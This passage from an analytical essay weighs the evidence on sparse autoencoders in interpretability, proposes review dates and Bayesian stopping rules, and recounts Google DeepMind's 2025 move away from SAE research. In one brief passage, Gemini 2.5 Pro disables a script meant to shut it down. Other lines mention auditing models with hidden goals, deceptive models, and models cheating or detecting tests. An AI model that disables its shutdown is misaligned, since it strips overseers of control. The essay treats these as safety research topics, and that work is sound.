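The evidence for one half of the pattern is strong. When somebody has named the target and can collect examples of it, a simpler method is usually at least as good as an SAE. This held for probing, for steering in AxBench, for unlearning and for the tests of Sonnet 4.5. Jørgensen and Hansen came closest to an exception, but they let the SAE determine which concepts to test. *Position* itself does not treat the rule as absolute and mentions a growing number of good SAE results with known concepts.

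SAEs have helped people discover things, but that does not show they are the best tool for discovery. Logistic regression found the same faults in the datasets as SAEs did, semantic search could have solved the auditing game, and varied prompting did better than SAEs in AuditBench. The clearest case in which an SAE beat several serious rivals is generating hypotheses.

Many of these comparisons are unfair to SAEs in one respect, because it is easier to design a method that finds an answer once the answer is known. Kantamneni and colleagues noticed the faults in CoLA with an SAE before they showed that logistic regression could find them. Marks and colleagues already knew what the fastest team had found when they tested the search by meaning. A fair test of discovery has to hide the answer from every method. AuditBench hid it from its agent, and SAEs did not do especially well there.

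*Position* proposed in June 2025 that SAEs are especially good at discovery. It did so to reconcile results that people already had, and Lakatos gave little credit for accommodating known facts. AuditBench came nine months later, so it was a real test of the idea, and the result was mostly unfavourable. Someone who wants to fund SAEs for discovery should therefore ask for blind tests against good rival methods, with both people and AI agents doing the searching.

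### The trend from 2024 to late 2026

A method that is behind but catching up deserves more patience than one that has stopped improving. Kantamneni and colleagues looked for such a trend by comparing eight kinds of SAE, published between October 2023 and December 2024, on the same layer of a small Gemma model. Probes on the newer kinds scored slightly better in ordinary conditions, but the improvement was not statistically significant and was much smaller than the differences among SAEs.

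Steering shows the largest gain. SAEs averaged 0.165 in AxBench in January 2025. Sixteen months later, Jørgensen and Hansen used them to reach about the level of LoRA, which had scored around 0.6 on the same model. The two studies tested different concepts, so part of the gain may come from easier targets. Both used SAEs from Gemma Scope, which Google DeepMind released in 2024, so better training of SAEs cannot explain the improvement. Jørgensen and Hansen had found a better way to choose latents. This supports the claim that the early tests used SAEs badly, and it suggests that labelling work, which needs few resources, may be more useful than training new dictionaries.

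There is less evidence on how the newer designs perform on practical tasks. *C$^{2}$R* (2026) reduces two known faults, absorption and splitting. Splitting occurs when one concept breaks up into several narrower latents. The paper's baselines were four other kinds of SAE, so its results do not show that the gap to linear probes has narrowed. *Decoder-Preserving Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) tested a new design on 113 labelled tasks. Probes using one, two or five of its latents did no better than probes using latents from a standard SAE, though this was a single comparison on a small model.

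Researchers continued to work on unlearning. *Don't Forget It! Conditional Sparse Autoencoder Clamping Works for Unlearning* (2025) claims success in its title. Farrell and colleagues asked in 2024 whether larger dictionaries would help, and *Understanding Sparse Autoencoder Dictionary Size for Unlearning and Mechanistic Interpretability in LLMs* (November 2026) was still examining the effect of size.

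Researchers have also applied SAEs to other kinds of model. *TRAIL-UKB* (November 2026) applies one to a model of how patients' diseases develop and compares it with baselines that include principal components and random directions. The SAE averaged 18.3 active latents at a time and the baselines about 14, so the comparison does not establish that the SAE is better at equal sparsity.

Newer SAEs may have improved in ways that the usual tests cannot detect. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, examined six measures from SAEBench, the standard set of tests, and concluded that researchers should stop using two of them, which at some settings gave an SAE a lower score the longer it trained. Chanin also trained four similar designs three times each, from different random starting points. On several measures, a different design scored highest in each of the three rounds.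 Only 7 of 34 scores reliably distinguished the designs, and four of those measured how well an SAE reconstructs activations, which Korznikov and colleagues had shown to be a poor guide to whether it finds the right features.

Years of small improvements to SAEs may therefore have been partly noise, and some real improvements may have gone unnoticed. The most reliable practical measure in Chanin's study was a version of the 113 probing tasks. Even on that measure, a difference of less than 0.008 between two single runs with five latents means little.

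Competing methods have also improved. The best tool in AuditBench that used model internals was the activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. To catch up, SAEs have to improve faster than methods like this one. Comparisons published up to late 2026 show that people have learned to use existing SAEs better, especially for steering, but they do not show that newer SAEs are closing the gap with simpler methods. A proposal to train new SAEs would be more convincing if it included several training runs of each design and a comparison with a linear probe or a good prompt.

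## Setting a review date

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) perform worse than simpler methods on most tasks, but that record doesn't show when to stop because, as Feyerabend pointed out, any programme might recover next year. A team can still decide when it will reconsider. Before the next stretch of work, it can write down the result that would justify continuing, the date by which it expects that result, and the best other use of the same people and money. It can also ask someone outside the programme to judge whether the team has achieved that result.

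Suppose a laboratory is thinking of training new SAEs to help investigators find hidden behaviour in models. It could require that, within 18 months, investigators with SAEs beat investigators with the best other tools in a blind test like AuditBench. The staff could otherwise work on activation oracles, which did better than SAEs in AuditBench. Somebody who works on neither method would choose the models and keep the answers secret. Everyone would also agree beforehand how large a win has to be, and that a loss ends the training of new SAEs. Otherwise supporters could dismiss a bad result by saying it was the wrong test.

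Naming the result first matters because a team can improve a metric for months without learning whether its method is useful. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda says that his team at Google DeepMind worked in the first half of 2024 on improving how well SAEs reconstruct activations, and that he learned little from it. Nobody knew how low the reconstruction error had to be, or what an SAE with a lower error could do that one with a higher error could not. A review in June 2024 would have shown better scores but given no reason to continue or stop.

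### Google DeepMind's two-week explorations

Google DeepMind sets review dates for individual projects. Researchers fix the length of an open-ended exploration in advance, and the team aims for two weeks. They can follow their curiosity during that time, but at least once every few days they stop to ask what the main idea is and whether they have found anything. At the end they look for a proxy task, a measurable task on which their insight should make a difference, and ideally talk to someone outside the project. If they have no proxy task but want to continue, they can set one more fixed period. After that they should try another approach or project.

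Researchers may choose the proxy task after the insight, and it can be as small as predicting the effect of a certain intervention. But the prediction should not be purely about interpretability concepts. For example, researchers might find that a latent affects the model and seems to represent awareness of being tested, and Google DeepMind regards this as weak evidence. It would be better evidence if steering with a vector made from test-related prompts changed how often the model resorts to blackmail.

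Constantin Venhoff and Iván Arcuschin followed roughly this path in a project that the team supervised. They compared a model trained to reason at length with its base model, and found that the two differed mainly at the start of certain sentences, such as those beginning with "Wait", where the reasoning model backtracks to go over its earlier work. The base model could also backtrack decently when given the "Wait", so they guessed that training had mostly taught the model when to do it. To test this, they generated text with the base model and used the reasoning model only to determine when to backtrack. This recovered a substantial part of the reasoning model's performance.

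The right length of time before a review depends on how long experiments take, what they cost and how many people are involved. The Google DeepMind team recommends a longer period where feedback is slow, as in designing new network architectures. It also wants its work as a whole to produce benefits within about ten years, partly because it thinks artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people, might be only two to five years away. The team says it would want quick feedback even if AGI were twenty years away, because it believes long-term progress usually consists of shorter steps that researchers can check.

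Two weeks, or four with the extension, would have been too short for at least one good project. A group on Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic wanted to know what the "Assistant", the character a chat model plays, consists of. They spent a month or two trying things without a clear goal before noticing that the direction along which activations varied most seemed to represent the Assistant. Only then could they ask practical questions, such as whether strengthening that direction would make a model harder to jailbreak. Google DeepMind grants that the project might have gone nowhere if the group had started with proxy tasks. It thinks looser limits suit Lindsey's team because the team has good judgement and early access to new models, where there is usually something interesting to find. But it thinks few other researchers are in the same position.

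A programme needs its own review date because these limits are unsuitable for deciding whether to continue it. SAE researchers could complete successful two-week projects for years without getting closer to a dictionary of the model's own concepts, and a ten-year horizon is too distant to guide near-term decisions.

### A stopping rule with numbers

In *The Financing of Innovation* (2001), the economists Bergemann and Hege modelled a research project that may be good or bad. A good project has the same chance of success in every period and a bad one never succeeds, so each failure makes it more likely that the project is bad. Funding the project remains efficient as long as the chance of success in the coming period, multiplied by the prize, is at least the cost of that period. The same reasoning applies when continuing means giving up the chance to work on something else.

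All the numbers in the following example are illustrative. Suppose a programme has a 40% chance of being viable. If it is viable, it has a 15% chance each year of producing the result that the team named in advance. If it is not viable, it will never produce it. Write $p_0$ for the initial chance that it is viable and $s$ for the yearly chance of success if it is. After $n$ barren years, meaning years without success, Bayes' rule gives

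$$p_n = \frac{p_0(1-s)^n}{p_0(1-s)^n + 1 - p_0}, \qquad q_n = s\,p_n$$

Here $p_n$ is the chance that the programme is viable given $n$ failures, and $q_n$ is its chance of success in the next year. The numerator is the chance that the programme was viable and failed $n$ times. The $1-p_0$ in the denominator is the chance that it was never viable, in which case failure was certain.

| Barren years | Chance that the programme is viable | Chance of success next year |
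|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40% | 6.00% |
| 3 | 29% | 4.36% |
| 4 | 26% | 3.87% |
| 6 | 20% | 3.01% |
| 7 | 18% | 2.64% |
| 9 | 13% | 2.01% |
| 10 | 12% | 1.74% |

Now suppose the team could work on a rival programme with a known yearly chance of success $r$. If $V$ is the value of success in the current programme and $W$ its value in the rival, the team should switch once

$$q_n V < r\,W$$

If success would be worth the same in both programmes and the rival has a 4% chance of success each year, the team switches after the fourth year without success. If the rival's chance is only 3%, the team switches after the seventh. If success in the current programme would be worth twice as much and the rival's chance is 4%, the current programme needs only a 2% annual chance to match the rival, so the team stays until the tenth year.

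After four barren years, the programme still has a 26% chance of being viable and could well recover, but the team leaves because another year is now worth more elsewhere. This limit on waiting follows from the team's own estimates and changes when the alternatives change. The team can also use it to decide how often to hold reviews. If the rival offers 4%, three barren years in a row would not make the team leave, so a yearly review would change the decision only if some other news arrived.

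The review date depends heavily on estimates that are themselves judgements. If the rival has a 4% chance of success each year and the prizes are equal, someone who starts with a 30% chance of viability should leave after the second barren year, while someone who starts with 60% should leave after the ninth. People who disagree can at least see which estimate they disagree about. Writing the estimates down early also holds supporters to their predictions. If they had said that a viable programme would succeed with a 50% chance each year, three barren years would cut the chance of viability from 40% to under 8%.

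### When the simple rule is wrong

The example is an easy case of a bandit problem, in which a gambler chooses between slot machines with uncertain payouts and learns about a machine only by playing it. *On the Optimal Amount of Experimentation in Sequential Decision Problems* (Rosenberg, Solan and Vieille, 2009) notes that the best strategy is to play the machine with the highest value of a certain index, but that people can rarely calculate the index exactly. In the example, the index is the expected prize in the coming year, because the programme's prospects only get worse until it succeeds.

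This simplicity depends on assuming that the two programmes cost the same per year, switching is free, and winning one prize leaves the other available. It also assumes that a year without success provides no other evidence, although real research produces partial results, and that the programme can succeed only once. If a first success would make others possible, a year of work may also reveal that the programme is viable, so the team should be more patient. Suppose both programmes can succeed repeatedly, with equal prizes, and a first success would prove the current one viable and leave it with a 15% chance every year from then on. If the rival has a 4% chance each year and the team discounts future successes at 10% a year, the team should switch after about ten years without success instead of four.

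Failures can also make success more likely next time. *Never-ending Search for Innovation* (2024) describes a researcher who looks for a parasite in soil and doesn't find it. She now has more reason to suspect that her methods can't detect it at all. But if they can, and the parasite lives in only one environment, it is now more likely to be in water. In the paper's model, this reasoning makes a researcher more optimistic about the remaining projects, so she never willingly abandons an active search.

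Supporters of SAEs could argue that each failed repair makes the next more likely to work if they had a complete list of possible repairs. Suppose there is a 40% chance that exactly one of ten repairs works, and all ten are equally likely. The first has a 4% chance. After five failures, the next has a 5% chance, and after nine failures, the last has a 6.25% chance. The chances rise only because the list is fixed. If supporters can add a new repair whenever an old one fails, a failure no longer makes the remaining ones more promising. Supporters who make this argument should therefore write down the list before starting.

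A team may also be unsure how hard the problem is. Nicholas Wu (2026), in *Solving Problems of Unknown Difficulty*, studied a solver who can pay to invent new approaches that may be sound or flawed. When the solver knows how hard the problem is, the best plan is to give each approach a fixed amount of effort and never return to it. When the difficulty is unknown, the best plan includes returning to earlier approaches. If a second approach also fails, the problem looks harder, so the first approach's failure is weaker evidence that the approach was flawed. In one of Wu's numerical examples, the solver spends 1.06 units of time on the first approach and the same on the second, then works on both for a while before inventing a third.

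If activation oracles and other competing methods also fail to reveal a model's own concepts, the task is probably hard, and the failure of SAEs is weaker evidence against SAEs in particular. A team that stops working on SAEs should therefore keep its code and data, and record what would lead it to resume. Smith and colleagues did part of this by naming the kinds of progress that might lead them to return to SAEs.

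### The cost of another year

Christopher Potts, a co-author of AxBench, estimated that retraining the first Gemma Scope collection would cost $210,000 to $350,000. Training the collection took over 20% as much computing as training GPT-3, or about $6.3 \times 10^{22}$ operations. A chip that performs $10^{14}$ useful operations a second would need about 175,000 hours, and Potts assumed a price of $1.20 to $2.00 an hour. The estimate leaves out the cost of running the language model to produce the activations and of storing about 20 million gigabytes of them. Potts also thinks he may have assumed too high a speed, which would make the true cost higher.

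A review costs much less than training another collection of SAEs. Potts says the AxBench team built its benchmark in a few months on a very small budget. A laboratory can therefore test existing SAEs on the job it wants new ones to do, and pay for new ones only if the results are encouraging.

The money Google DeepMind spent on Gemma Scope is a sunk cost, which no decision can recover. Under Bergemann and Hege's rule, only the coming period's cost counts. But past spending can lower the cost of future work, as it did for Jørgensen and Hansen, who used Gemma Scope's existing SAEs for steering. That is a good reason to try more cheap projects like theirs, but not to train a larger collection of SAEs.

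If the two programmes cost different amounts per year, a team should compare their expected prizes per dollar. In the example, a programme that costs half as much as its 4% rival deserves ten years, the same as one with twice the prize. If it costs twice as much as the rival, the team should never have started it, because it would need an 8% chance in its first year and has only 6%.

AI agents change these calculations by making research cheaper and faster. Google DeepMind says that some interpretability investigations have become systematic enough for agents to carry out. If agents double the speed of both programmes, the team will make four years' worth of attempts in two calendar years and should switch then. If they speed up only the current programme, the team should give it five calendar years, which will cover ten years' worth of attempts. Wu finds that when the difficulty is known,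 a solver should spend less effort on each approach if new approaches become easier to invent or sound ones give results faster. A team using agents should therefore usually set an earlier review date, unless the agents help its own method much more than the alternatives. That could happen with SAEs, since long lists of latents confused the agent in AuditBench and a better agent might make better use of them. A laboratory could check by repeating the test with the same SAEs and a newer agent.

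### Why an outsider should judge

Bergemann and Hege warn that researchers who see bad signs may not report them, because they are overconfident or want the search to continue. In Wu's model, researchers stay with an approach too long even when they want success as soon as possible. They do all the work of thinking up a new approach but receive only a share of the reward, so the old approach looks better to them than to their funder. An SAE researcher would likewise have to learn a new method and give up some expertise, while most of the benefit would go to others. An outside judge would not have this personal stake in SAEs, and for the same reason should not work on the rival method.

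A review date is useful only if people expect the funder to keep to it. Bergemann and Hege compare an investor who watches the project closely with one who cannot see how the researcher uses the money, and find that the project is worth more with the distant investor. The close investor cannot credibly promise to stop, so the researcher can gain by spending the money on other things and asking for more. The distant investor sticks to a time limit, which makes delay less attractive. Few scientists pocket their grants, so the model exaggerates the danger, but a friendly funder who always renews may cause a milder form of the same problem.

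The same model also shows how distrust can end good research early. Funding stops before the efficient point under both arrangements. With the close investor, it stops no later than when the chance that the project is good has fallen to twice the level at which stopping would be efficient. Researchers therefore benefit from reporting honestly, because a funder who trusts their reports can wait longer.

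### Deadlines and breakthroughs

In a comment on Google DeepMind's post, the AI safety researcher Richard Ngo objected to choosing work by its expected impact, the team's comparative advantage and whether it will prove useful within ten years. Ngo thinks this reasoning leads people away from important discoveries, which often come from open-ended curiosity. In what Ngo called a provocative version of the claim, it is nearly impossible to predict how the most important breakthroughs will change the world. Newton could not have foreseen the effects of mechanics, or Darwin those of evolution, especially before they had developed their theories. Ngo added that considering only plans that would work within ten years creates a feeling of scarcity and tension.

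David Bau, who runs an interpretability laboratory, took a similar view in a talk published as *In Defense of Curiosity* (2025). He gave the example of Galileo, who in 1609 improved the spyglass from threefold to twentyfold magnification and showed the Venetian Senate how to spot distant ships with it. The senators doubled his salary. Galileo then turned the telescope to the sky, with no practical reason to do so, and saw the moons of Jupiter. A reader objected that Galileo had long been thinking about the major scientific questions of his time and hoped the telescope would help answer them. Bau agreed and added some of this background.

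Galileo's case is compatible with a review date. He already had the instrument and a question that his observations could help answer, and looking at the sky took little effort. A two-week exploration would have given him room to do this. Newton and Darwin support Ngo's argument better, since nobody could have justified their work by its later uses. But reviewers can ask for a scientific result instead of a practical one. Google DeepMind says that researchers who simply want to understand networks have less need for a theory of impact, though they should still test their insights on objective tasks.

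In the post, the team had also conceded that strict time limits might sacrifice breakthroughs. Its members disagree about how much curiosity-driven work there should be, but agree that some of the field should do it. They expect too many researchers to choose such work anyway, because they enjoy it. They also think it is harder to know which ideas are great than to persevere with one. They describe the two weeks as a check-in, after which people may continue if they still have ideas or see signs of progress, or may try another approach to the same hard problem.

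This reply is reasonable, but it weakens the rule. Talented teams rarely run out of ideas, so they would rarely have to stop if having more ideas were enough to continue. The limit of one extension is much more useful because it requires a result that someone else can check.

Rohin Shah, who leads Google DeepMind's AGI safety and alignment team, answered Ngo more directly. Shah thinks the vast majority of progress comes from incremental work, and that such work can substantially reduce the risks from AI. Ngo then explained that the complaint was about engineering that might make models safer without anyone understanding why. Ngo accepts that such engineering may help, but thinks this would take luck and that the work can easily do harm. Shah replied that nearly any action might do harm and that the expected benefit is still large. They disagree mostly about what kind of work makes AI safer,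 so a different time limit would not settle the disagreement.

Proxy tasks may also distort a programme even if the dates are generous. A 2026 forum post, *the pragmatic interpretability trap*, argues that the work that survives will be whatever beat the baselines, whether or not it produced understanding. Google DeepMind acknowledges the danger of optimising too hard for a proxy. A lie detector that catches only open admissions could get a perfect score and miss real deception. The team therefore advises researchers to keep asking how they could succeed at the task without advancing their real goal, and notes that a task can test understanding, as the auditing game did.

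Time pressure may help or hinder new ideas. In Wu's model, a very patient solver spends a long time on each approach, and a little more impatience leads to new ones sooner. But if the solver is already impatient, more impatience makes them put off the work of inventing anything. Wu notes that this agrees with psychological research in which people were most creative under moderate pressure. Ngo's worry about scarcity is therefore more plausible for a two-week limit than for a review after several years.

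Someone who expects a breakthrough can also include it in the stopping rule as a larger prize. With a rival at 4%, a prize ten times the rival's would justify waiting until the twentieth year without success, and a prize a hundred times the rival's until the thirty-fourth. Both waits are far longer than four years, but still limited. The supporter also has to explain why this programme in particular might produce such a breakthrough. If nobody can predict where breakthroughs will come from, that justifies letting some people follow their curiosity, but it doesn't give them a reason to work on SAEs in particular.

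## Google DeepMind's decision to move effort away

In April 2024, Google DeepMind's interpretability team worked mainly on sparse autoencoders (SAEs). Google DeepMind said the team's two main goals were to scale SAEs to larger models and to do more basic science on them. Eleven months later the team moved most of its effort elsewhere. It had not published a review date or a stopping rule, so outsiders have to work out its reasoning from what its members wrote at the time and afterwards.

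### What stopped in March 2025

Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues announced that their team was giving lower priority "for the moment" to "fundamental SAE research", meaning work on understanding and improving SAEs. The team kept SAEs as a tool and was most enthusiastic about using them to explore puzzling failures in a model, as Anthropic's auditing teams had done. It thought that none of the related methods, including transcoders and crosscoders (which learn one dictionary for several layers or models at once), was likely to transform the field soon, and that perhaps none ever would.

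The team planned to work on model diffing, which compares two models to see how they differ, and on models deliberately trained to deceive. It also wanted to interpret "thinking" models, which write out long chains of reasoning before answering. It would consider returning to SAE research if it found an especially important and tractable direction, or if someone made significant progress on the core faults.

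In March 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team stopped trying to improve sparse autoencoders, but it still called interpreting the concepts in a model's activations a crucial problem. People sometimes wrongly summarise this as Google DeepMind abandoning mechanistic interpretability.

The summary is more accurate for December 2025, when the team gave up near-complete reverse-engineering of networks as its goal. Google DeepMind conceded that this was giving up "in a strictly technical sense". But it thought that making advanced AI safe doesn't require complete reverse-engineering, and it wanted some researchers to keep pursuing it. It also said its new approach was broader than mechanistic interpretability, because it includes any work that either uses a model's internals or tries to explain its behaviour. This covers probes that detect misuse without explaining it, as well as reading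 a model's written reasoning to find out why it misbehaved, without examining its internals.

### The failed applications

Smith and colleagues called the harmful-intent results disheartening but "not enough to pivot on their own". They gave at least as much weight to other researchers' failures with SAEs in probing (Kantamneni and colleagues), unlearning (Farrell and colleagues) and steering (Wu and colleagues). Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, had also found that linear probes detected deceptive behaviour better than SAE probes did.

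These studies covered different tasks, but Nanda co-authored the probing study, and Arthur Conmy, another member of the team, co-authored the unlearning study. Both researchers had put a lot of work into SAEs, so prejudice against the method is unlikely to explain the results. The overlap matters more for the choice of tasks, because people with similar ideas about what SAEs should be good at may all overlook the same promising uses if they choose most of the tests, which was Marks's complaint.

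The results also got worse as the tests got stricter. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, a summary of the probing study, calls the study's results "substantially more negative" than those in a post from a few months earlier.

### Absorption, missing concepts and other faults

In the exchange that Marks copied from X, Nanda named four faults: absorption, composition, missing features and low sensitivity.

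Absorption follows from the way researchers train SAEs. Suppose that a text about any animal produces one unit of activity along a direction $a$, and a text about dogs produces an additional unit along $d$, at right angles to $a$. An SAE could have one latent for animals and another for dogs. Both would then be active at 1 on a text about dogs, and the sparsity penalty would be $2\lambda$. But the dog latent could instead point along both directions at once:

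$$a + d = \sqrt{2}\left(\frac{a+d}{\sqrt{2}}\right)$$

The bracket is a direction of length 1, so a single latent with the value $\sqrt{2}$ reproduces the activity exactly, with a penalty of only $1.41\lambda$. Training therefore favours an SAE whose animal latent is inactive on texts about dogs. Anyone who trusts the label "animals" and uses that latent as a detector will miss every text about dogs. Penalising the number of active latents instead of the sum of their sizes doesn't help, because one active latent still incurs a smaller penalty than two.

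Matryoshka SAEs counter this by requiring the whole dictionary, and also a small part of it on its own, to reconstruct the activity. If the small part has no dog latent, the animal latent has to fire on dogs.

Composition is a related fault, in which one latent stands for a combination of concepts that a person would treat as separate. A latent has low sensitivity if it fails to activate on many texts that fit its description, as the "living room" latent did in French. Missing features are concepts that have no latent in the dictionary. Google DeepMind later noted that larger SAEs pick up concepts that smaller ones had left in the reconstruction error. This suggests that the error contains real concepts as well as noise, and the team saw no sign that the error was going away.

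The team thought some faults could be fixed, and the March announcement included one repair. Some latents fired on more than 10% of tokens and often had no recognisable meaning. Smith and colleagues largely got rid of them by adding a penalty that grows with the square of how often a latent fires, which made reconstruction slightly worse. But they were unsure whether the repaired SAEs were better. Scores for how well a language model could describe the latents showed no clear pattern when every latent counted equally. When frequently firing latents counted for more, the repaired SAEs tended to score higher than the standard version. The team preferred the weighted score because a dictionary can contain thousands of meaningful latents that hardly ever fire and a few meaningless ones that account for most of the firing.

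This repair shows how researchers can fix one fault after another without learning whether the SAE has become more useful, and so without knowing whether the programme is progressing.

### Too few convincing successes

The team was also troubled by how rarely SAEs had clearly beaten a good baseline. In Nanda's words, "if SAEs are awesome, it really should not be this hard" to find good uses for them. Some of the successes involved concepts that SAEs capture easily, such as whether a piece of text is a regular expression (a pattern used to search text). But the team saw "signs of life" in auditing, in generating hypotheses about datasets and in removing concepts from image generators.

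The strength of this argument depends on how hard people had looked for successful uses of SAEs. Hundreds of researchers had used SAEs by March 2025, but most of the careful comparisons with baselines were only a few months old. The people who ran these comparisons had often picked tasks on which they expected SAEs to do well, though. The shortage of successes was therefore a good reason to stop treating SAEs as the centre of the field, but a weaker reason to think that nobody would find important uses for them later.

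Smith and colleagues found it unexpectedly hard to draw conclusions from such tests. SAEs may succeed because of a lucky choice of task, or fail because the task doesn't suit them. Even several successes may not be enough to justify training SAEs.

The team lowered its estimates of both the chance of success and the value of success, $V$. It had hoped that a little extra work would make models easy to read, but it now expected SAEs to be one useful tool among several. In the stopping rule from the economics of research, either change brings the switching date forward.

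### The retrospective of December 2025

Nine months later, the Google DeepMind team criticised its past work more harshly than it had in March, writing that it had spent much of 2024 on SAEs and had made "significant tactical errors". It had measured progress by how accurately an SAE reconstructed activations at a given level of sparsity. Its researchers found designs that scored better and showed that SAEs could be scaled to frontier models without failing. But the team had taken up SAEs to find out whether they could turn any activation into something readable, and it learned little about that in the six months after Bricken and colleagues published *Towards Monosemanticity*.

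The Google DeepMind team learned far more from a wrong prediction about a practical task than from its old measures. It doubted that it could have decided with any confidence to move effort away from sparse autoencoders (SAEs) if it had kept to those measures. The team also admitted that in 2024 it had expected SAEs to make it easier to steer a model away from an abstract concept such as awareness of being tested. Anthropic's work on Claude Sonnet 4.5 did not support this expectation.

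The team wrote the retrospective to persuade other researchers to use proxy tasks, so it had a reason to stress what went wrong without them. The team's 2024 work also produced Gemma Scope, which AxBench and many later studies relied on. Without Gemma Scope, it would have been much harder for outsiders to show that SAEs were underperforming.

Even so, the team could have run the harmful-intent experiment before 2025, since it used one open model, a few thousand prompts and SAEs from the 2024 collection, with some extra training.

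### Pragmatic interpretability and its premises

By December, the team was applying the same lesson to all its work. Under what it calls pragmatic interpretability, researchers start from a problem that matters for making AGI safe, choose a proxy task that tracks progress on it, and try the simplest methods first. They develop a more complicated method only if the simple ones fail.

In one investigation, Gemini 2.5 Pro was solving maths problems at a command line and sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down before it finished. This looked like self-preservation. The team read the model's written reasoning and found that the model was confused about whether finishing the problems or allowing the shutdown took priority. When the researchers stated in the prompt that shutdown took absolute precedence, the model always complied. They had planned to use more elaborate methods only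 if needed, and they never examined the model's internals.

The approach rests partly on the team's ten-year horizon and its view that AGI may be only a few years away. If AGI comes that soon, the first dangerous systems will probably resemble today's language models, so experiments on today's models are more informative. The team also thinks it is most important to prepare for the earliest arrival dates, because its work can make the most difference if AGI comes early.

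The team grants that someone who is confident that AGI is decades away, or that it will work quite differently, has less reason to hurry. Its preference for quick feedback, which applies on any timeline, matters more for the decision about SAEs, because even a researcher with thirty years to spare would have learned little from reconstruction scores in 2024.

The team also had reasons that did not depend on dates. Newer models do more things worth investigating, such as cheating on tasks or detecting that they are being tested, and researchers can now train a model to have a particular hidden goal and then check whether a method finds it. Complete reverse-engineering had also come to look harder. Models now work through long tasks in many steps, using tools and randomly sampled text, which makes the computation much more complicated. When an experimenter disables one component of a network,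 others may compensate, so the experiment understates that component's role.

The team remained excited about SAE research with a goal such as uncovering evidence that a model is scheming. It objected to reducing reconstruction error for its own sake because it could not say what larger goal that served.

### Why the team released Gemma Scope 2

On 19 December 2025, less than three weeks after the retrospective, the team announced one of the largest public collections of SAEs, built by McDougall and colleagues. In the subtitle of its blog post, the team presented the collection as help for the AI safety community.

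The suite covers Gemma 3, a family of open models in five sizes from 270 million to 27 billion parameters, each in a basic version and a chat version. According to Google DeepMind's *Announcing Gemma Scope 2*, every layer of all ten models has SAEs at three places, along with transcoders. They come in two dictionary sizes, about 16,000 and 262,000 latents, and at two levels of sparsity. Four layers of each model have a wider choice of SAEs, with up to a million latents. The suite also contains crosscoders that span four layers, and cross-layer transcoders for the two smallest model sizes.

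Having learned about the faults of earlier SAEs, the team trained the suite with a penalty on latents that fire too often and a version of the Matryoshka loss to reduce absorption. For the chat models, it adapted the SAEs trained on the base models, as Smith and colleagues had recommended in March.

Google DeepMind addressed the apparent contradiction in one sentence, saying that it had given fundamental research on SAEs a lower priority but hoped the suite would be useful to the community. These positions are consistent, because a team can think its researchers' time is better spent elsewhere than on improving a tool and still share the current version. A shared suite also saves outsiders the expense of training their own SAEs, and that expense was one of the team's main complaints about them. *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026), a study from the following May,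 introduces the suite as part of its groundwork.

The release is harder to reconcile with the team's view that the field had put too much into SAEs. Free, well-documented SAEs attract more people to the method, especially newcomers, and the team arranged for ARENA, a training course for AI safety researchers, to switch its exercises from the 2024 collection to the new one. A suite this large also takes staff and computing that could have gone to other work. The release makes most sense if the SAEs are mainly for exploration and testing, since a researcher can now compare an SAE with a linear probe on a recent model without having to train the SAE first.

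### SAEs at Google DeepMind in 2026

The team's published work in 2026 has mostly been on topics other than SAEs. In *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)*, Shah and Farquhar (2026) mention SAEs as the team's focus two years earlier and as part of Gemma Scope 2. The interpretability researchers had since helped to build probes into Gemini's defences against misuse and worked on "model forensics", which investigates whether malign intent caused a suspicious action, as in the shutdown case.

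Model diffing, one of the plans from March 2025, had also produced results. Josh Engels, a member of the team, reports that very simple AI agents can reliably find interesting differences in how two models behave. Shah and Farquhar add that several alignment projects had already used such agents. Google DeepMind's *GDM Interp Progress Updates* lists five posts from mid-2026, on awareness of tests, diffing agents and three aspects of how fine-tuning affects safety. None of the posts has SAEs in its title.

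Nanda, the team's leader, remains interested in reading activations with other tools. In 2026 he posted work on the J-lens, which reads an activation by estimating which words it makes the model more likely to say, and on an improved version called the R-lens. He also presented WorkspaceBench, a set of 3,356 questions that test how accurately a tool can describe a model's intermediate steps from its activations. Some of these posts describe personal projects or work with students, so they do not all reflect the laboratory's priorities.

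The team never said how much progress would count as significant, so nobody can say for certain whether the conditions for a return to SAE research have been met. There has been some progress. In *Resurrecting the Salmon*, O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby (2025) trained SAEs only on medical text, which freed latents for medical concepts and improved reconstruction. This eases the problem of missing concepts for people who know which subject they care about, but not for people looking for unknown dangers. The team's own suite also includes a remedy for absorption. Neither development brought the team back to SAE research. In AuditBench, SAEs helped an investigating agent less than other tools did, which gave the team little reason to reconsider.

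### Judging the decision

The team handled the evidence well. It made a prediction that could be proved wrong, tested SAEs against a strong baseline and published the result, although it counted against about a year and a half of the team's own work. The test it chose would be useful even if SAEs failed, since the task could then serve as a benchmark for later SAEs. The team waited for results from several tasks before moving effort away, and it distinguished the case against improving SAEs from the case against using them.

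The team was less careful about deciding in advance what a failure would mean. After seeing the result, its members became unsure whether even an ideal SAE should have beaten a linear probe on unfamiliar data. If they had asked this beforehand, they might have added a test that an ideal SAE would have to pass, such as the comparison using reconstructed activations, and made it the main result.

The largest omission was a date for reviewing the work. For much of 2024 the team had no result that would have led it to stop, and it reconsidered when it got bad news. A team that reviews its work only after bad news risks leaving during a temporary setback. The later record suggests that this is unlikely to have happened here, but the team could not have known that in March 2025.

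The March announcement also said little about how valuable the alternatives were. Under the stopping rule, a poor outlook for SAEs justifies leaving only if the same people could do better elsewhere. The harmful-intent experiment gave some evidence that they could, because the linear probe that beat the SAEs was accurate, ready to use and needed little compute. Smith and colleagues noticed this at once and expected probes to be useful for monitoring frontier models. By 2026 probes were part of Gemini's defences. The case for model diffing and the other new directions was much more speculative, and the team published its general argument for them only in December.

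Only insiders judged the programme, and the usual worry about insiders is that they will persist too long. These researchers had built their reputations partly on SAEs and still moved away from them, which makes their verdict more believable than a decision to continue would have been.

The decision was sound for a laboratory that wanted practical safety methods within a few years, and it probably came at least six months too late. Its weakest part is still the vague promise to return to SAEs. An SAE whose latents have good descriptions can, in principle, answer the questions in WorkspaceBench, so the team could fix this now by stating how far an SAE would have to outscore the J-lens there for researchers to be put back on the method.

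## Anthropic's continued investment and why the laboratories diverged

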